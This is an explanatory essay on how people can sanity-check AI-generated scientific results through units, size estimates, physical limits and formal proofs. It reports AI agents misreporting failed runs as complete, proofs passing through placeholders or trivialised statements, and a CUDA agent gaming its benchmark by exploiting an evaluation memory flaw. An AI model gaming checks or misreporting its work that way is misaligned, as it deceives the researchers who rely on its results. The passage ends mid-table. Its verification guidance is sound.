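# Sanity checks on AI-produced scientific results: the skills they require and which of them are at risk

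## What a sanity check can show about a machine-made result

A sanity check is a quick test that a correct result must pass and that many wrong results fail. A probability of 1.3 fails one, and so does a formula for a length whose units work out to seconds. A person can run such a test without knowing how the result was produced, and scientists have long run them on their own algebra, students' lab reports and other people's papers. Full verification means checking every step on which a result depends, or redoing the work, and it can take as long as the original work did.

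The difference in effort matters more now that AI systems produce so much of the material. Researchers hand literature searches, database queries, data cleaning and whole analyses to AI agents (AI models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter), and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes work that took hours or days being done in minutes. The result may be a number, a derivation, a merged dataset, a script or, in theoretical fields, a finished paper. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) assigned groups of commercially available agents a field and told them to keep making progress, but gave them no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks, on subscriptions that cost 800 dollars a month, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas, 22 of them complete drafts. Gusev and Bernal Neira found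 no major scientific error in the part they checked. But they expect a full review to take months, and on the first day of one run the agents wrote more notes than the two of them could read in a week.

Readers short of time used to judge a paper first by its writing, because careful prose and tidy notation were an imperfect but useful sign of careful work. This no longer holds for text written with large language models (LLMs). *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the complexity of manuscripts' language with their peer review outcomes, and reports that the usual positive link turned negative where an LLM had helped with the writing. That does not make polish a warning sign. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) sorted 69,209 health informatics articles with an automatic classifier and found that LLM assistance is not simply a marker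 of weaker scholarship. A paper's style probably now carries little information about its content, in either direction.

Fortune (2026) reports one explanation from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: a language model that meets a gap in an argument tends to fill it with something plausible, and it has no reputation to lose if the filler is wrong. An agent's own report of success is weak evidence too. In a 2026 test on 97 scientific workflows that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarize, three quarters of the failed runs in one widely used agent program still ended with a message that the work was complete. (Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test.)

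### What a pass and a failure are worth

A sanity check can pass a wrong result (a miss) or fail a correct one (a false alarm). In principle it should never raise a false alarm, but this can happen when people misremember a constant or test a formula in conditions where it was never meant to hold.

In a made-up but reasonable example, an agent produces 1,000 results, 20% of which are wrong, and a sanity check flags 60% of the wrong results and 5% of the right ones. The check then flags 120 wrong results and 40 right ones, so a flagged result has a 75% chance (120/160) of being wrong. Of the 840 results that pass, 80 are wrong, or about 9.5%.

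Failing a sanity check is much more informative than passing one. If a check flags 60% of wrong results and 5% of correct ones, a failure multiplies the odds of error by 0.60/0.05 = 12, while a pass multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. A failure is therefore reason enough to stop and look for an error. Most sanity checks are probably lopsided in this way, since they rarely flag good work and let a fair amount of bad work through.

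A second check of the same quality helps a lot if its misses are independent of the first one's. It catches 60% of the 80 remaining errors, leaving 32 errors and 722 correct results, so the chance of error drops to about 4%. If the second check catches only a quarter of the errors the first one missed, the chance of error is 7.7%. If it catches none of them, the chance of error rises a little, to 10%, because the second check has thrown out only correct results, 38 of them.

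Sanity checks are more useful in combination when they catch different errors. A formula that is too large by a factor of two passes a check of its units and usually passes a rough estimate of its size, so running both doesn't help catch that error. Trying the formula in a limiting case (an extreme or simplified setting with a known answer) would expose it.

The starting error rate of 20% matters as much as the quality of the check. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a partly automated search through 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 212 candidate solutions, and of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct and only 13 meaningful. With more than two thirds of candidates wrong, a result that passed the check in the example would still have a 48% chance of being wrong. If only 2% of results were wrong, four out of five alarms would be false. Interpreting a pass therefore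 requires some idea of how often the system errs on that kind of task.

### Bounded and unbounded checks

The 60% catch rate was also made up, and for some results no quick check has a catch rate close to that. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), an essay on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded from unbounded checks and draws teaching principles from the distinction. A bounded check confirms a candidate answer locally and with little effort, without reconstructing the work. The standard example is an eigenvector, a vector v that a matrix A only stretches, so that Av = λv for some number λ. Suppose an agent reports that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has the eigenvector (1, 1) with λ = 3. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), which is 3 times (1, 1), so the report is correct. Anyone who can multiply a matrix by a vector can do this check, including people who could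 not have found the eigenvector. Substituting a solution back into its differential equation works the same way. Osano also counts tests of limiting cases and of the order of magnitude (the size of a quantity to the nearest power of ten) as bounded checks.

The multiplication does not test whether that matrix was the right description of the problem. Osano's example of an unbounded check is deciding whether a population grows exponentially or logistically, with growth that slows as it nears a ceiling. Each model's solution satisfies its own equation perfectly, and the two curves nearly coincide while the population is small. Choosing between them takes knowledge of the organism, the food supply and the data. Similar judgment is needed to decide whether a boundary condition was appropriate, or whether a step in a proof is valid or only plausible. Osano argues that such checks take essentially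 the same competence as doing the work, and often more, since a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

People most want AI's help with loosely defined modelling, unfamiliar problems and research-level reasoning, and according to Osano those are the tasks without a bounded check. Osano argues from examples, and nobody seems to have counted how often this holds. The evidence Osano cites on proofs comes from undergraduates, who often judged a purported proof by its format and symbols, and professional scientists presumably do better. The claim seems right as a tendency but is too strong as a rule. The best exception is a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, which can take research-level reasoning to find and still have a bounded check.

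The Jacobian conjecture was a famous open problem about polynomial maps F from n complex variables to n complex variables. The Jacobian determinant of F, which one computes from its derivatives, shows how F stretches space around each point. Where it is not zero, F has an inverse nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, F has a polynomial inverse on the whole space. On July 20, 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables, which came out of work by the AI model Claude Fable:

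$$F(x,y,z) = \big((1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\;\; y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big)$$

Two calculations refute the conjecture. The determinant is −2 at every point, which computer algebra confirms at once. F also sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A patient reader can check these three values by hand.

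The map was harder to find than to check. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao pointed out that the determinant of such a map could have degree as high as 18, so 1,329 coefficients all have to vanish together. (The post prints 1,299, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument. There are 1,330 possible coefficients, and only the constant one may be nonzero.) The map consists of three polynomials, and a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the example, but he called the verification extremely quick. Within a day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had confirmed both calculations in the proof-checking system Isabelle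 and extended the result to every higher dimension. They make no claim about two dimensions, where Tao described the conjecture as still open.

In this case the bounded check fully verifies the result, because the refutation depends on nothing else. The result is a counterexample, which is a single object that anyone can test, however hard it was to find. If the conjecture had been true, its proof would have had to cover every polynomial map of the relevant kind, and substitution could not have verified it.

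### What a computer-checked proof settles

Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean make something close to a bounded check possible even for general theorems. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows by the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, and the proof rests on no unproved assumptions, the formal statement is true unless the kernel has a bug. This holds regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), for example, runs to 1,945,081 lines of Lean, more than anyone will read line by line.

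A proof can compile in Lean and still rely on an unproved assumption. In one audit that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 19 of 44 proofs that compiled used a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. This is easy to catch, because Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem. But in another project, 34 of 71 tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. The list of assumptions doesn't show this, because the proof is sound but the shortcut has changed what the statement means.

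The kernel therefore doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Miller (2026), in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, gives a clear example. The Vlasov equation describes the average motion of very many interacting particles, and Miller directed an AI system that formalized a derivation of it. The definition of a solution required an identity to hold for every smooth "test function" that is zero outside some bounded region. But in the current version of Lean's library, the symbol the code used for "smooth" had come to mean "analytic", a stricter property, and the only analytic function that is zero outside a bounded region is zero everywhere. The identity then had to hold only for the zero function, so anything counted as a solution. The code still compiled, but Miller caught the error with a thirty-second check and had to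 correct it in twelve places.

Such mismatches are common enough to plan for. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers on five collections of Lean problems and their variants. They got 4,833 warnings, including duplicates across versions. For 398 of these, a machine could certify the fault, such as a theorem whose conditions nothing can satisfy. Some faults arise because Lean's conventions differ from those used on paper. For natural numbers in Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), agents translated a verified C compiler into Lean, and the first full audit found 1,091 propositions that had been reduced to the statement "True". AI review does not reliably catch such faults. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a formalization of statistical learning theory, three false statements went undetected through several rounds of the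 AI's own review while the agent kept restructuring proofs that could never work. A human found the problem by constructing counterexamples.

How much reading does this leave? Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured it for ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. The statements that someone has to read make up 0.263% of the code, a ratio of 379 to 1. But they contain 218 definitions written for the occasion, where the standard library would have offered ones that many people had already examined. One of the ten, a counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes about infinite groups, was still in dispute four weeks later. Its formal statement is 223 lines long, and the public record showed no qualified specialist who had read it and reported on what it means. (The critics' main objection, that the groups fail a required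 condition, looks weak. By Kallel and El Louadi's own account the statement includes that condition in its standard form, so the kernel has covered it.)

Kallel and El Louadi go further and argue that no machine can do this reading even in principle. To test mechanically whether a formal statement matches an informal question, one first needs a formal version of the question, and the same doubt applies to that version. This regress shows only that the match can't be proved. An AI system can still read both versions and give a fallible opinion, as an expert does, and Gusev and Bernal Neira propose rechecking a random sample of such opinions to find out whether people or agents err more often. Until someone has those error rates for the case at hand, a named person who knows the subject should read the formal statement.

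### The checks in working order

Most of science has no equivalent of the kernel that checks formal proofs in mathematics. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, notes that physics relies on mathematical consistency and reproducible experiments, biology on laboratory tests, and medicine on clinical trials, with no universal procedure for checking results. In almost any field, though, a scientist can run a series of partial checks, starting with those that take the least effort. The effort estimates below are rough guesses for someone who knows the field.

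| Check | What it needs | What it costs | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units and dimensions | The units of every quantity in the formula | Seconds to minutes | Missing factors that carry units, mixed unit systems |
| Size estimate | A few reference values from memory | Minutes | Answers wrong by a power of ten or more |
| Limits, symmetries, conservation laws | Special cases with a known answer | Minutes to an hour | Wrong signs, lost terms, many wrong numerical factors |
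| Substitution | An equation that the answer must satisfy | Minutes, less by computer | Wrong solutions, though not a wrong equation |
| Size of the reported effect | Typical effects in the field | Minutes | Findings too strong to be true, models that saw the test data in advance |
| Plausibility of the data | A sense of how real measurements scatter, repeat and go missing | Minutes to hours | Invented, duplicated or damaged data |
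| Instrument and sample | Hands-on experience with the apparatus | Hours, or a new control measurement | Signals that come from the equipment or the preparation |
| Analysis code | Programming skill, test inputs with known answers | Hours | Wrong columns, silent defaults, steps missing from the write-up |
| Recomputation | Command of a second method | Hours to weeks | Most errors peculiar to the first method |
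| Another AI system | A different model, and the ability to judge its objections | Minutes of human time | Slips in long texts and code, except those that both models make |
| Formal statement of a checked proof | Knowledge of both the subject and the formal language | Minutes to days | A valid proof of the wrong claim |

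## Checking units and dimensions

Checking a formula's units is a good first step because it takes about a minute and requires no knowledge of where the formula came from. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, time, mass or a combination of these, and a unit is a fixed amount of it. Metres and feet, for example, are both units of length. The check concerns dimensions, but Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) note in *Sensemaking of physics equations* that people mostly apply it to units.

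To run the check, write down the units of every symbol and work through the formula. Both sides must come out the same, and so must any terms that the formula adds or subtracts. Whatever stands inside an exponential, a logarithm or a sine must be a pure number. (The exponential e^x equals 1 + x + x²/2 + …, so if x were a time, the sum would add a number to a time and to a squared time.)

Hofmann and colleagues use the example of an object that falls through a fluid with drag proportional to its speed. Its velocity is

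$$v(t) = g\tau + (v_0 - g\tau)\,e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad \tau = m/k$$

where v₀ is the starting velocity, g the acceleration of gravity (m/s²), m the mass (kg) and k the drag coefficient (kg/s). Then m/k is in seconds, gτ is in metres per second like v₀, and t/τ is a pure number, so the formula passes. Suppose an AI agent had inverted the fraction and reported τ = k/m. Now gτ is in m/s³, which nobody can add to a velocity, and the exponent is in seconds squared, so the formula fails.

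A correct formula can occasionally appear to fail a unit check. The rule of thumb "maximum heart rate = 220 − age" seems to subtract years from beats per minute. The units do match, because age is multiplied by an unwritten factor of one beat per minute per year, but the formula gives the wrong answer if someone enters the age in months. The expression log R − log R₀ also looks wrong because it takes the logarithms of two lengths, but it equals log(R/R₀), and the ratio R/R₀ is dimensionless. It's best to combine such terms before judging them.

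### Working out what a formula should look like

One can also use the Buckingham pi theorem to predict a formula from the dimensions of its quantities before deriving it. If a law relates N quantities whose units combine K independent dimensions, the theorem guarantees that one can rewrite the law as a relation among N − K dimensionless combinations of those quantities. If there is only one such combination, it must be a constant, since there is nothing left for it to depend on.

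The standard example is the energy E of a nuclear explosion, which one can estimate from the radius R of the fireball at a time t after the detonation and the density ρ of the surrounding air. That makes four quantities and three dimensions (mass, length and time), so there is one combination. To find it, Mone and Seshadri (2024), in *Revisiting Taylor and the Trinity Test*, write E = Kρᵃ Rᵇ tᶜ, where K is now a pure number, and match the dimensions. Energy is mass × length² / time². Only the density contains mass, so a = 1. Only t contains time, so c = −2. The density brings in length⁻³, so R has to supply length⁵, and b = 5:

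$$E = K\,\frac{\rho R^5}{t^2}$$

Take K = 1, ρ = 1.2 kg/m³ and a radius of 140 m at 0.025 seconds. The energy is then 1.0 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 25 kilotons of TNT. This looks excellent for the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. The official yield was long 21 kilotons, and Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, raised it to 24.8 ± 2 on the basis of new radiochemical measurements. (Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, got only 9.1 ± 4.5 from similar material, but they match that figure to fission in the plutonium core alone.)

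The close agreement is partly luck, because 140 m is probably too large. Díaz (2020), in *Explosion analysis from images*, fitted a line to measurements from 25 photographs. That line implies a radius of about 132 m at 0.025 seconds, which gives 18 kilotons. The energy depends on the fifth power of the radius, so a 6% difference in the radius changes the energy by about a third. The formula also leaves out the energy that escaped as radiation, so its result should be somewhat below the total yield.

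The physicist G. I. Taylor could calculate K only because he worked from the equations for the flow of air behind the shock wave. A popular story wrongly credits him with finding the yield by dimensional analysis alone. K is 0.856 for ordinary air, and Taylor estimated the yield at 16.8 kilotons. K runs from 0.49 to 1.73 over the range of gas properties that Taylor considered, and Díaz treats it as a coincidence that the value for air makes the naive version work so well.

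Díaz also points out that a single radius and time can't test the formula, because some energy will always fit them. One can test it with several pairs of measurements. In *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion*, Taylor checked that R^(5/2) grew in proportion to t, as the formula requires, from a radius of 20 m to 185 m.

The pi theorem also shows how much a check of dimensions can catch. If the variables form only one dimensionless combination, the dimensions fix every exponent, so a formula with R³ in place of R⁵, or t in place of t², fails the check. If the pressure p of the surrounding air also matters, there are two combinations, Et²/(ρR⁵) and pR³/E, and a formula that multiplies ρR⁵/t² by any function of the second still passes. In the Trinity example, leaving out the pressure does little harm because pR³ is only about 0.3% of E, but a check of dimensions can't show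 this. Mone and Seshadri start with seven variables, which form four combinations, so many wrong formulas would pass.

### Errors with the right dimensions

Checking units doesn't catch errors in dimensionless factors such as 4π, as Hofmann and colleagues stress. For example, the period of a pendulum of length l is 2π√(l/g). If an agent drops the 2π, the units are still correct, but the calculated period of a one-metre pendulum is 0.32 seconds instead of 2.0. The check also doesn't catch a wrong sign or the omission of a term like log(4π), which three AI models missed in one calculation.

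The check also misses a wrong quantity that has the right dimension. Someone who put the fireball's diameter into the blast formula instead of its radius would get an energy 32 times too large, about 800 kilotons. They could also use the wrong air density, since the shock compresses the air to as much as six times its normal density, and either value gives an energy in joules. Torque and energy also have the same dimension, so the check wouldn't catch one being mistaken for the other.

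Theoretical physicists often choose units in which the speed of light c equals 1, so it drops out of their formulas. This is convenient, but it gives energy, momentum and mass the same dimension. The kinetic energy of a slow particle with mass m and momentum p is p²/2m, but in these units the wrong formula p/2 also passes a dimensional check. Restoring c afterwards doesn't expose the error, because p/2 becomes pc/2, which has the dimension of energy. If Planck's constant and the gravitational constant are also set to 1, no dimensions remain to check. Checking dimensions can catch such errors only if the physicist keeps the constants in the derivation or redoes the doubtful step with them.

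Much of biology, medicine, social science and machine learning has the same problem, though not by choice, because odds ratios, correlations, p-values and accuracy scores are pure numbers. Part of the method still works if one treats the things being counted as units. For example, multiplying infections per person-year by person-years gives infections, and a regression slope must have the outcome's unit divided by the predictor's. This catches a slope per year that an agent has reported as a slope per decade, but it's a much weaker check than physicists have.

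### Numbers that travel without their units

A quantity can also have the right dimension but the wrong unit, and NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter that way on September 23, 1999. The spacecraft fired small thrusters to remove the spin that built up in its flywheels, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force times time) and wrote it to a file for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the file was supposed to be in newton-seconds, but the program used pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated every push by that factor. The firings also came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The spacecraft was supposed to pass Mars at an altitude of 226 km, but a later reconstruction gave 57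 km, and it could not have survived below 80 km.

Every formula in both programs could have been dimensionally correct, and a factor of 4.45 is small enough that many rough estimates of size wouldn't reveal the error. Comparing the results with a second source, the spacecraft's own software, might have revealed it. That software did the calculation in metric units and sent the resulting velocity changes to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn that these data were available until long after launch. In April 1999, within about a week of first using the files, they noticed that something was wrong, but they pursued it by e-mail instead of through the formal reporting system. The error was also harder to detect because most of the thrust pointed across the line of sight to Earth, where Doppler tracking can't measure it directly.

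Software can prevent some of this by storing each quantity as a number plus a unit, as Python libraries such as Pint and Astropy do. If a script adds metres to feet, the library converts one into the other. If it adds metres to seconds or takes the exponential of a length, the script stops with an error. The programming language F# can check units before a program runs. Asking an agent to write its analysis this way takes little effort and automates the most tedious part of the check.

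These tools largely replace the human check inside a program, but someone still has to declare the unit of each number read from a file. If the Orbiter's navigators had used such a library, they would presumably have labelled the incoming numbers as newton-seconds, because the specification required that unit, and the library would not have caught the error. The file needed to state the unit, and the program that wrote it needed to take that unit from the calculation rather than from a fixed label.

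A reviewer of an agent's code should therefore check where bare numbers enter and leave, and where the code strips off a unit (with `.magnitude` in Pint or `.value` in Astropy). Stripping the unit is an easy way to get rid of an error message. The libraries also share most of the weaknesses of checking by hand. Pint, for instance, treats the radian as a pure number, so it will accept an angular frequency where the formula needs an ordinary one, which differs by a factor of 2π.

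### How rarely people make the check

Most of the evidence on checking units comes from physics students. Wilcox, Caballero and colleagues (2013), in *ACER*, analysed exams at the University of Colorado Boulder. One exam gave 45 students a formula for the motion of a projectile with air drag and asked them to approximate it, first for very short times and then around a particular later time. No student spontaneously checked either answer. Checking the units would have exposed an error in 10% of 42 solutions to the first part and 33% of 40 solutions to the second. For example, some students had lost the variable t while working and attached it to a term in the last line, which turned a length into a length times a time.

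Students in that research did somewhat better on an exam about electric potential, where 8% of 172 made some explicit check, but they almost always checked a limiting case, not units. *A cross-context look at upper-division student difficulties with integration* (Wilcox and Corsiglia, 2019) later examined 329 exam solutions on gravity, electricity and magnetism. A units check would have caught an error in 78 of them, but only 3 showed one. Checking limiting cases would have caught an error in 62, and 10 showed such a check. (Elsewhere the paper says 20 students made either check, which doesn't match these counts but is still only 6%.) Some students may have checked in their heads, though in interviews none spontaneously checked a final expression either.

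The students mostly knew how to check units. When an exam question told them to do so, 80% of 71 students did it correctly. In the 2013 interviews, four out of five students got stuck because they couldn't remember the units of the electric constant ε₀, but all of them managed once they saw that they could compare their formula with the familiar one for a point charge, which contains the same constant. Sikorski, White and Landay (2017), in *Uptake of solution checks by undergraduate physics students*, also found that every student in an advanced course could check answers in several ways. Those students turned to units most readily and made strikingly little use of numerical values. It isn't clear why they checked units so much more readily than students did in the Colorado exams, but time pressure may be part of the reason.

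Beginners seem to have a more basic problem. *Introductory student interpretation of validity checks of expressions* reports on 214 written answers to a question about how to check a formula for the speed of a block on a ramp. Most students apparently misunderstood the question, and some proposed deriving the formula again, which is full verification rather than a sanity check.

Working scientists are presumably better at checking units than students in an exam, but they may not be passing the habit on. Hofmann and colleagues surveyed 31 physicists at one university about five ways of making sense of equations, including dimensional analysis. The physicists called these methods indispensable but said their own courses could spend more time on them.

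Some students Wilcox and Corsiglia interviewed said they checked units or limits only when they were particularly worried about a result and had time left. That is a bad rule for formulas from an AI system, because they look tidy and so rarely cause worry. A safer practice would be for the system to list the units of every symbol next to each formula it reports, and for a person to work through them every time.

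## Estimating the size of the answer

A formula with the right units can still give an answer a thousand times too large, and many numbers from an AI agent come without a formula. A rough estimate of the size helps in both cases, and takes a few minutes and some reference values from memory. It's best to make the estimate before seeing the agent's answer, because someone who already knows the answer can easily pick assumptions that lead to it. Asking the same AI model for the estimate is a poor substitute, since it may repeat its mistake.

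### Splitting a quantity into factors

Most people can't guess an unfamiliar quantity directly, but they can often guess the parts that multiply to give it. In a made-up example, an agent merges the records of every hospital in a city of one million people. It reports that staff filled 60 million tubes with inpatients' blood last year. A person who has not seen this figure could estimate it from four factors:

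| Factor | Low | High | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of residents admitted in a year | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Days per stay | 2.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Blood draws per day | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Tubes per draw | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |

The estimate is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 5 × 1 × 3 = 1.5 million tubes, so the agent's figure is 40 times too high. A common mistake in merging tables would explain this. If the agent matched each tube to every diagnosis in the patient's record, it counted most tubes many times.

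Each factor's value is the geometric mean of the low and high ends of its range, √(low × high), which is the same ratio away from both. For a range from 1 to 100, the geometric mean is 10. The ordinary average is about 50, which is 50 times the low end but only half the high end.

*Using math in physics* (Redish, 2020) describes how to teach physics students to estimate. They may not look anything up or use a calculator, and they must keep one or two significant figures and say where each number comes from. For the number of blades of grass in a square metre of lawn, a student gets full credit for picturing the grass against a thumb joint, counting about 10 blades per centimetre, and working up to 100 per square centimetre and a million per square metre. A student who simply assumes the same figure gets no credit. Showing the steps gives other people something to check, which the final figure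 alone does not.

Redish also wants students to know some sizes by heart. For example, a typical animal cell is 10 to 20 microns across, and a bacterium about 1 micron. If an agent reports ordinary bacteria 15 microns across in a microscope image, anyone who remembers these sizes can see that it has probably misread the image's scale.

### How large a disagreement matters

Redish accepts answers within a factor of two or more of the right one. How much more depends on the number of uncertain factors. Suppose each of the four factors in the hospital example is uncertain by a factor of 2, in the sense that this is one standard deviation. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and when errors are independent, their variances add:

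$$\sigma = \sqrt{4}\times\log_{10}2 = 2 \times 0.301 = 0.602, \qquad 10^{0.602} = 4$$

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of 4, not 16, because some guesses will be too high and others too low. A tenfold disagreement is 1/0.602 = 1.7 standard deviations, which is a warning. A hundredfold disagreement is 3.3, which is close to proof that something is wrong. The 40-fold disagreement about the blood tubes is 2.7 standard deviations. If the figure were correct, an honest estimate would be that far off less than 1% of the time.

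If errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, one can also work out how well the check performs. Suppose a person investigates whenever the machine's answer and the estimate differ by a factor of ten or more:

| The machine's answer is | Chance that the person investigates |
|---|---|
| Correct | 10% |
| 2 times too large | 14% |
| 10 times too large | 50% |
| 100 times too large | 95% |

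A four-factor estimate is almost useless for detecting a twofold error, and it detects a tenfold error only half the time. It becomes reliable when the error is about a hundredfold. Using fewer or better-known factors makes the estimate more precise. With two factors instead of four, a tenfold disagreement is 2.3 standard deviations.

These figures are probably optimistic. People tend to make their brackets too narrow, and if each quantity is really uncertain by a factor of 3, the product is uncertain by a factor of 9 and a tenfold disagreement means very little. The errors also may not be independent. In the lawn example, the number of blades per centimetre enters twice, so an error of a factor of 2 in it becomes a factor of 4 in the answer. Someone who guesses high on all four quantities in the blood estimate can be off by the full factor of 16.

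Even a hundredfold disagreement doesn't show which of the two numbers is wrong. The person may have left out a factor or misunderstood what the agent was counting, which perhaps included outpatients or covered ten years instead of one. It makes sense to look for a mistake in the person's estimate first, since that takes a minute and checking the agent's work can take hours.

Sometimes the factors are given, so the reader doesn't have to guess them. Suppose a safety limit for a contaminant is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, and an agent reports that the limit for a 60 kg adult is 42,000 nanograms per day. Six times seven is 42, and the two factors have four zeros between them, so the right answer is 420,000. Because neither factor is a guess, the tenfold disagreement is certainly an error and not just a sign of a possible one.

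Working out what such an error affects still takes some care. A daily intake of 35,000 nanograms is 83% of the wrong limit but only 8% of the right one, so a claim that exposure comes close to the limit is false. The error doesn't change the measured concentrations or the estimated daily intake, and it may not affect an argument that the contaminant should not be in the product at all.

### Comparing the answer with a physical limit

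A physical limit is a better yardstick than a guess, because no correct result can go beyond it. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends such a comparison in *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to its benchmark for AI systems that write fast programs for graphics chips. (Programmers call these programs kernels. They have nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.)

Multiplying two N × N matrices in the usual way takes about 2N³ operations, because each of the N² entries in the result needs N multiplications and nearly as many additions. For N = 4096, this is 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at roughly 60 trillion operations a second in ordinary single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic, so it needs at least about 2.3 milliseconds.

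The H100 also has special units for multiplying matrices, which perform about 990 trillion operations a second on less precise 16-bit numbers. For those the Stanford lab calculates a minimum of 0.138 milliseconds. The chip must also read both matrices from memory and write the result, which takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, and the longer of the two times is the limit. Someone who used the single-precision peak to judge a 16-bit program would get a limit 16 times too strict and could raise a false alarm. (Counting operations doesn't give an absolute limit, since Strassen's algorithm saves an eighth of the multiplications each time one applies it. But every method has to read the inputs and write the result.)

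This kind of arithmetic was enough to cast doubt on a claim that the Japanese company Sakana AI made in February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes an agent that rewrites operations from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, as faster programs in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Most of the gains were modest, and on the 186 of 250 tasks where the agent at least matched PyTorch, the median program was 1.52 times as fast. But Sakana also advertised on the project's web page speed-ups of 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices and 381 times for instance normalization, a step that rescales data inside a neural network.

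A lower triangular matrix has only zeros above its diagonal, so a program that multiplies two of them and skips the zeros needs about a sixth of the operations of a full multiplication. If the matrices are 4096 × 4096 in single precision, PyTorch might do the full multiplication in 3 milliseconds, not far from the minimum of 2.3. Skipping the zeros lowers the minimum to 0.38 milliseconds, so the program can be at most 8 times as fast as PyTorch. A speed-up of 147 times would mean finishing in 0.02 milliseconds. Even the faster matrix units couldn't achieve that, because moving the three single-precision triangles (two inputs and the result) to and from memory takes 0.03 milliseconds.

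The paper itself contained another clue. Lange and colleagues remarked that matrix multiplication was hard to speed up because existing programs were already highly optimized. In their tests of different settings, the best programs for the triangular task ran at 0.4 to 4.4 times PyTorch's speed, which is within the limit.

A very large speed-up can be right, though. The paper also reports a 57-fold speed-up for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, where everything off the diagonal is zero. If PyTorch does the full multiplication, it needs at least 2.3 milliseconds for matrices of the same size. A better program only has to read one matrix, rescale its rows and write the result, which can take as little as 0.04 milliseconds at the memory's speed. So a 57-fold speed-up is possible, although this doesn't prove that the program was correct.

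The cause came out within days. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the programs and found that they cheated the evaluation. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces a statement in which the company apologized and explained that its agent had sometimes escaped the correctness test by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation program. The Stanford lab describes a trick of this sort, in which the program computes nothing and the evaluation code reads its "answer" from memory that still holds the reference program's correct result. Checking a result against a physical limit requires only the chip's data sheet, and it can show that there must be a trick, though not what the trick is.

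This check also catches only the most extreme cases. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter benchmark that Sakana's researchers built later. When they ran a new version of their system on 200 of the old tasks, the average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 once they left out the tasks with loopholes. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times, but a fake speed-up of 2 times could easily stay within the limit.

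The Stanford lab therefore advises inspecting any program that comes very close to the limit, since good programs usually fall somewhat short of it, and reading the code behind any very high score. For example, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own agents with Sakana's by taking the fastest supposedly correct program in Sakana's archive for each of 59 problems. It used a reviewing step to look for cheating, and moved on to the next fastest program whenever cheating was found.

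### How often people notice a wrong number

All this assumes that people react when a number looks wrong. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested this on undergraduates with an on-screen calculator that gave wrong answers to certain problems. They counted a student as suspicious if the student typed the whole problem in again or entered the correct answer instead of the displayed one. In the first study the calculator added 15% to two answers. In the other two it added 120% to the same answers, and it also got the sign of one product wrong and added 3 to another. The table gives the number of suspicious students out of those who used the calculator on that problem:

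| Problem | Wrong answers shown | Study 1 (15%) | Study 2 (120%) | Study 3 (120%, with a prize) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 60, later 114 | 20 of 94 | 53 of 87 | 53 of 96 |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 648, later about 1,240 | 8 of 109 | 16 of 110 | 28 of 94 |
| −9 × −7 | −63 | | 42 of 72 | 29 of 75 |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 3.45 | | 26 of 99 | 36 of 94 |

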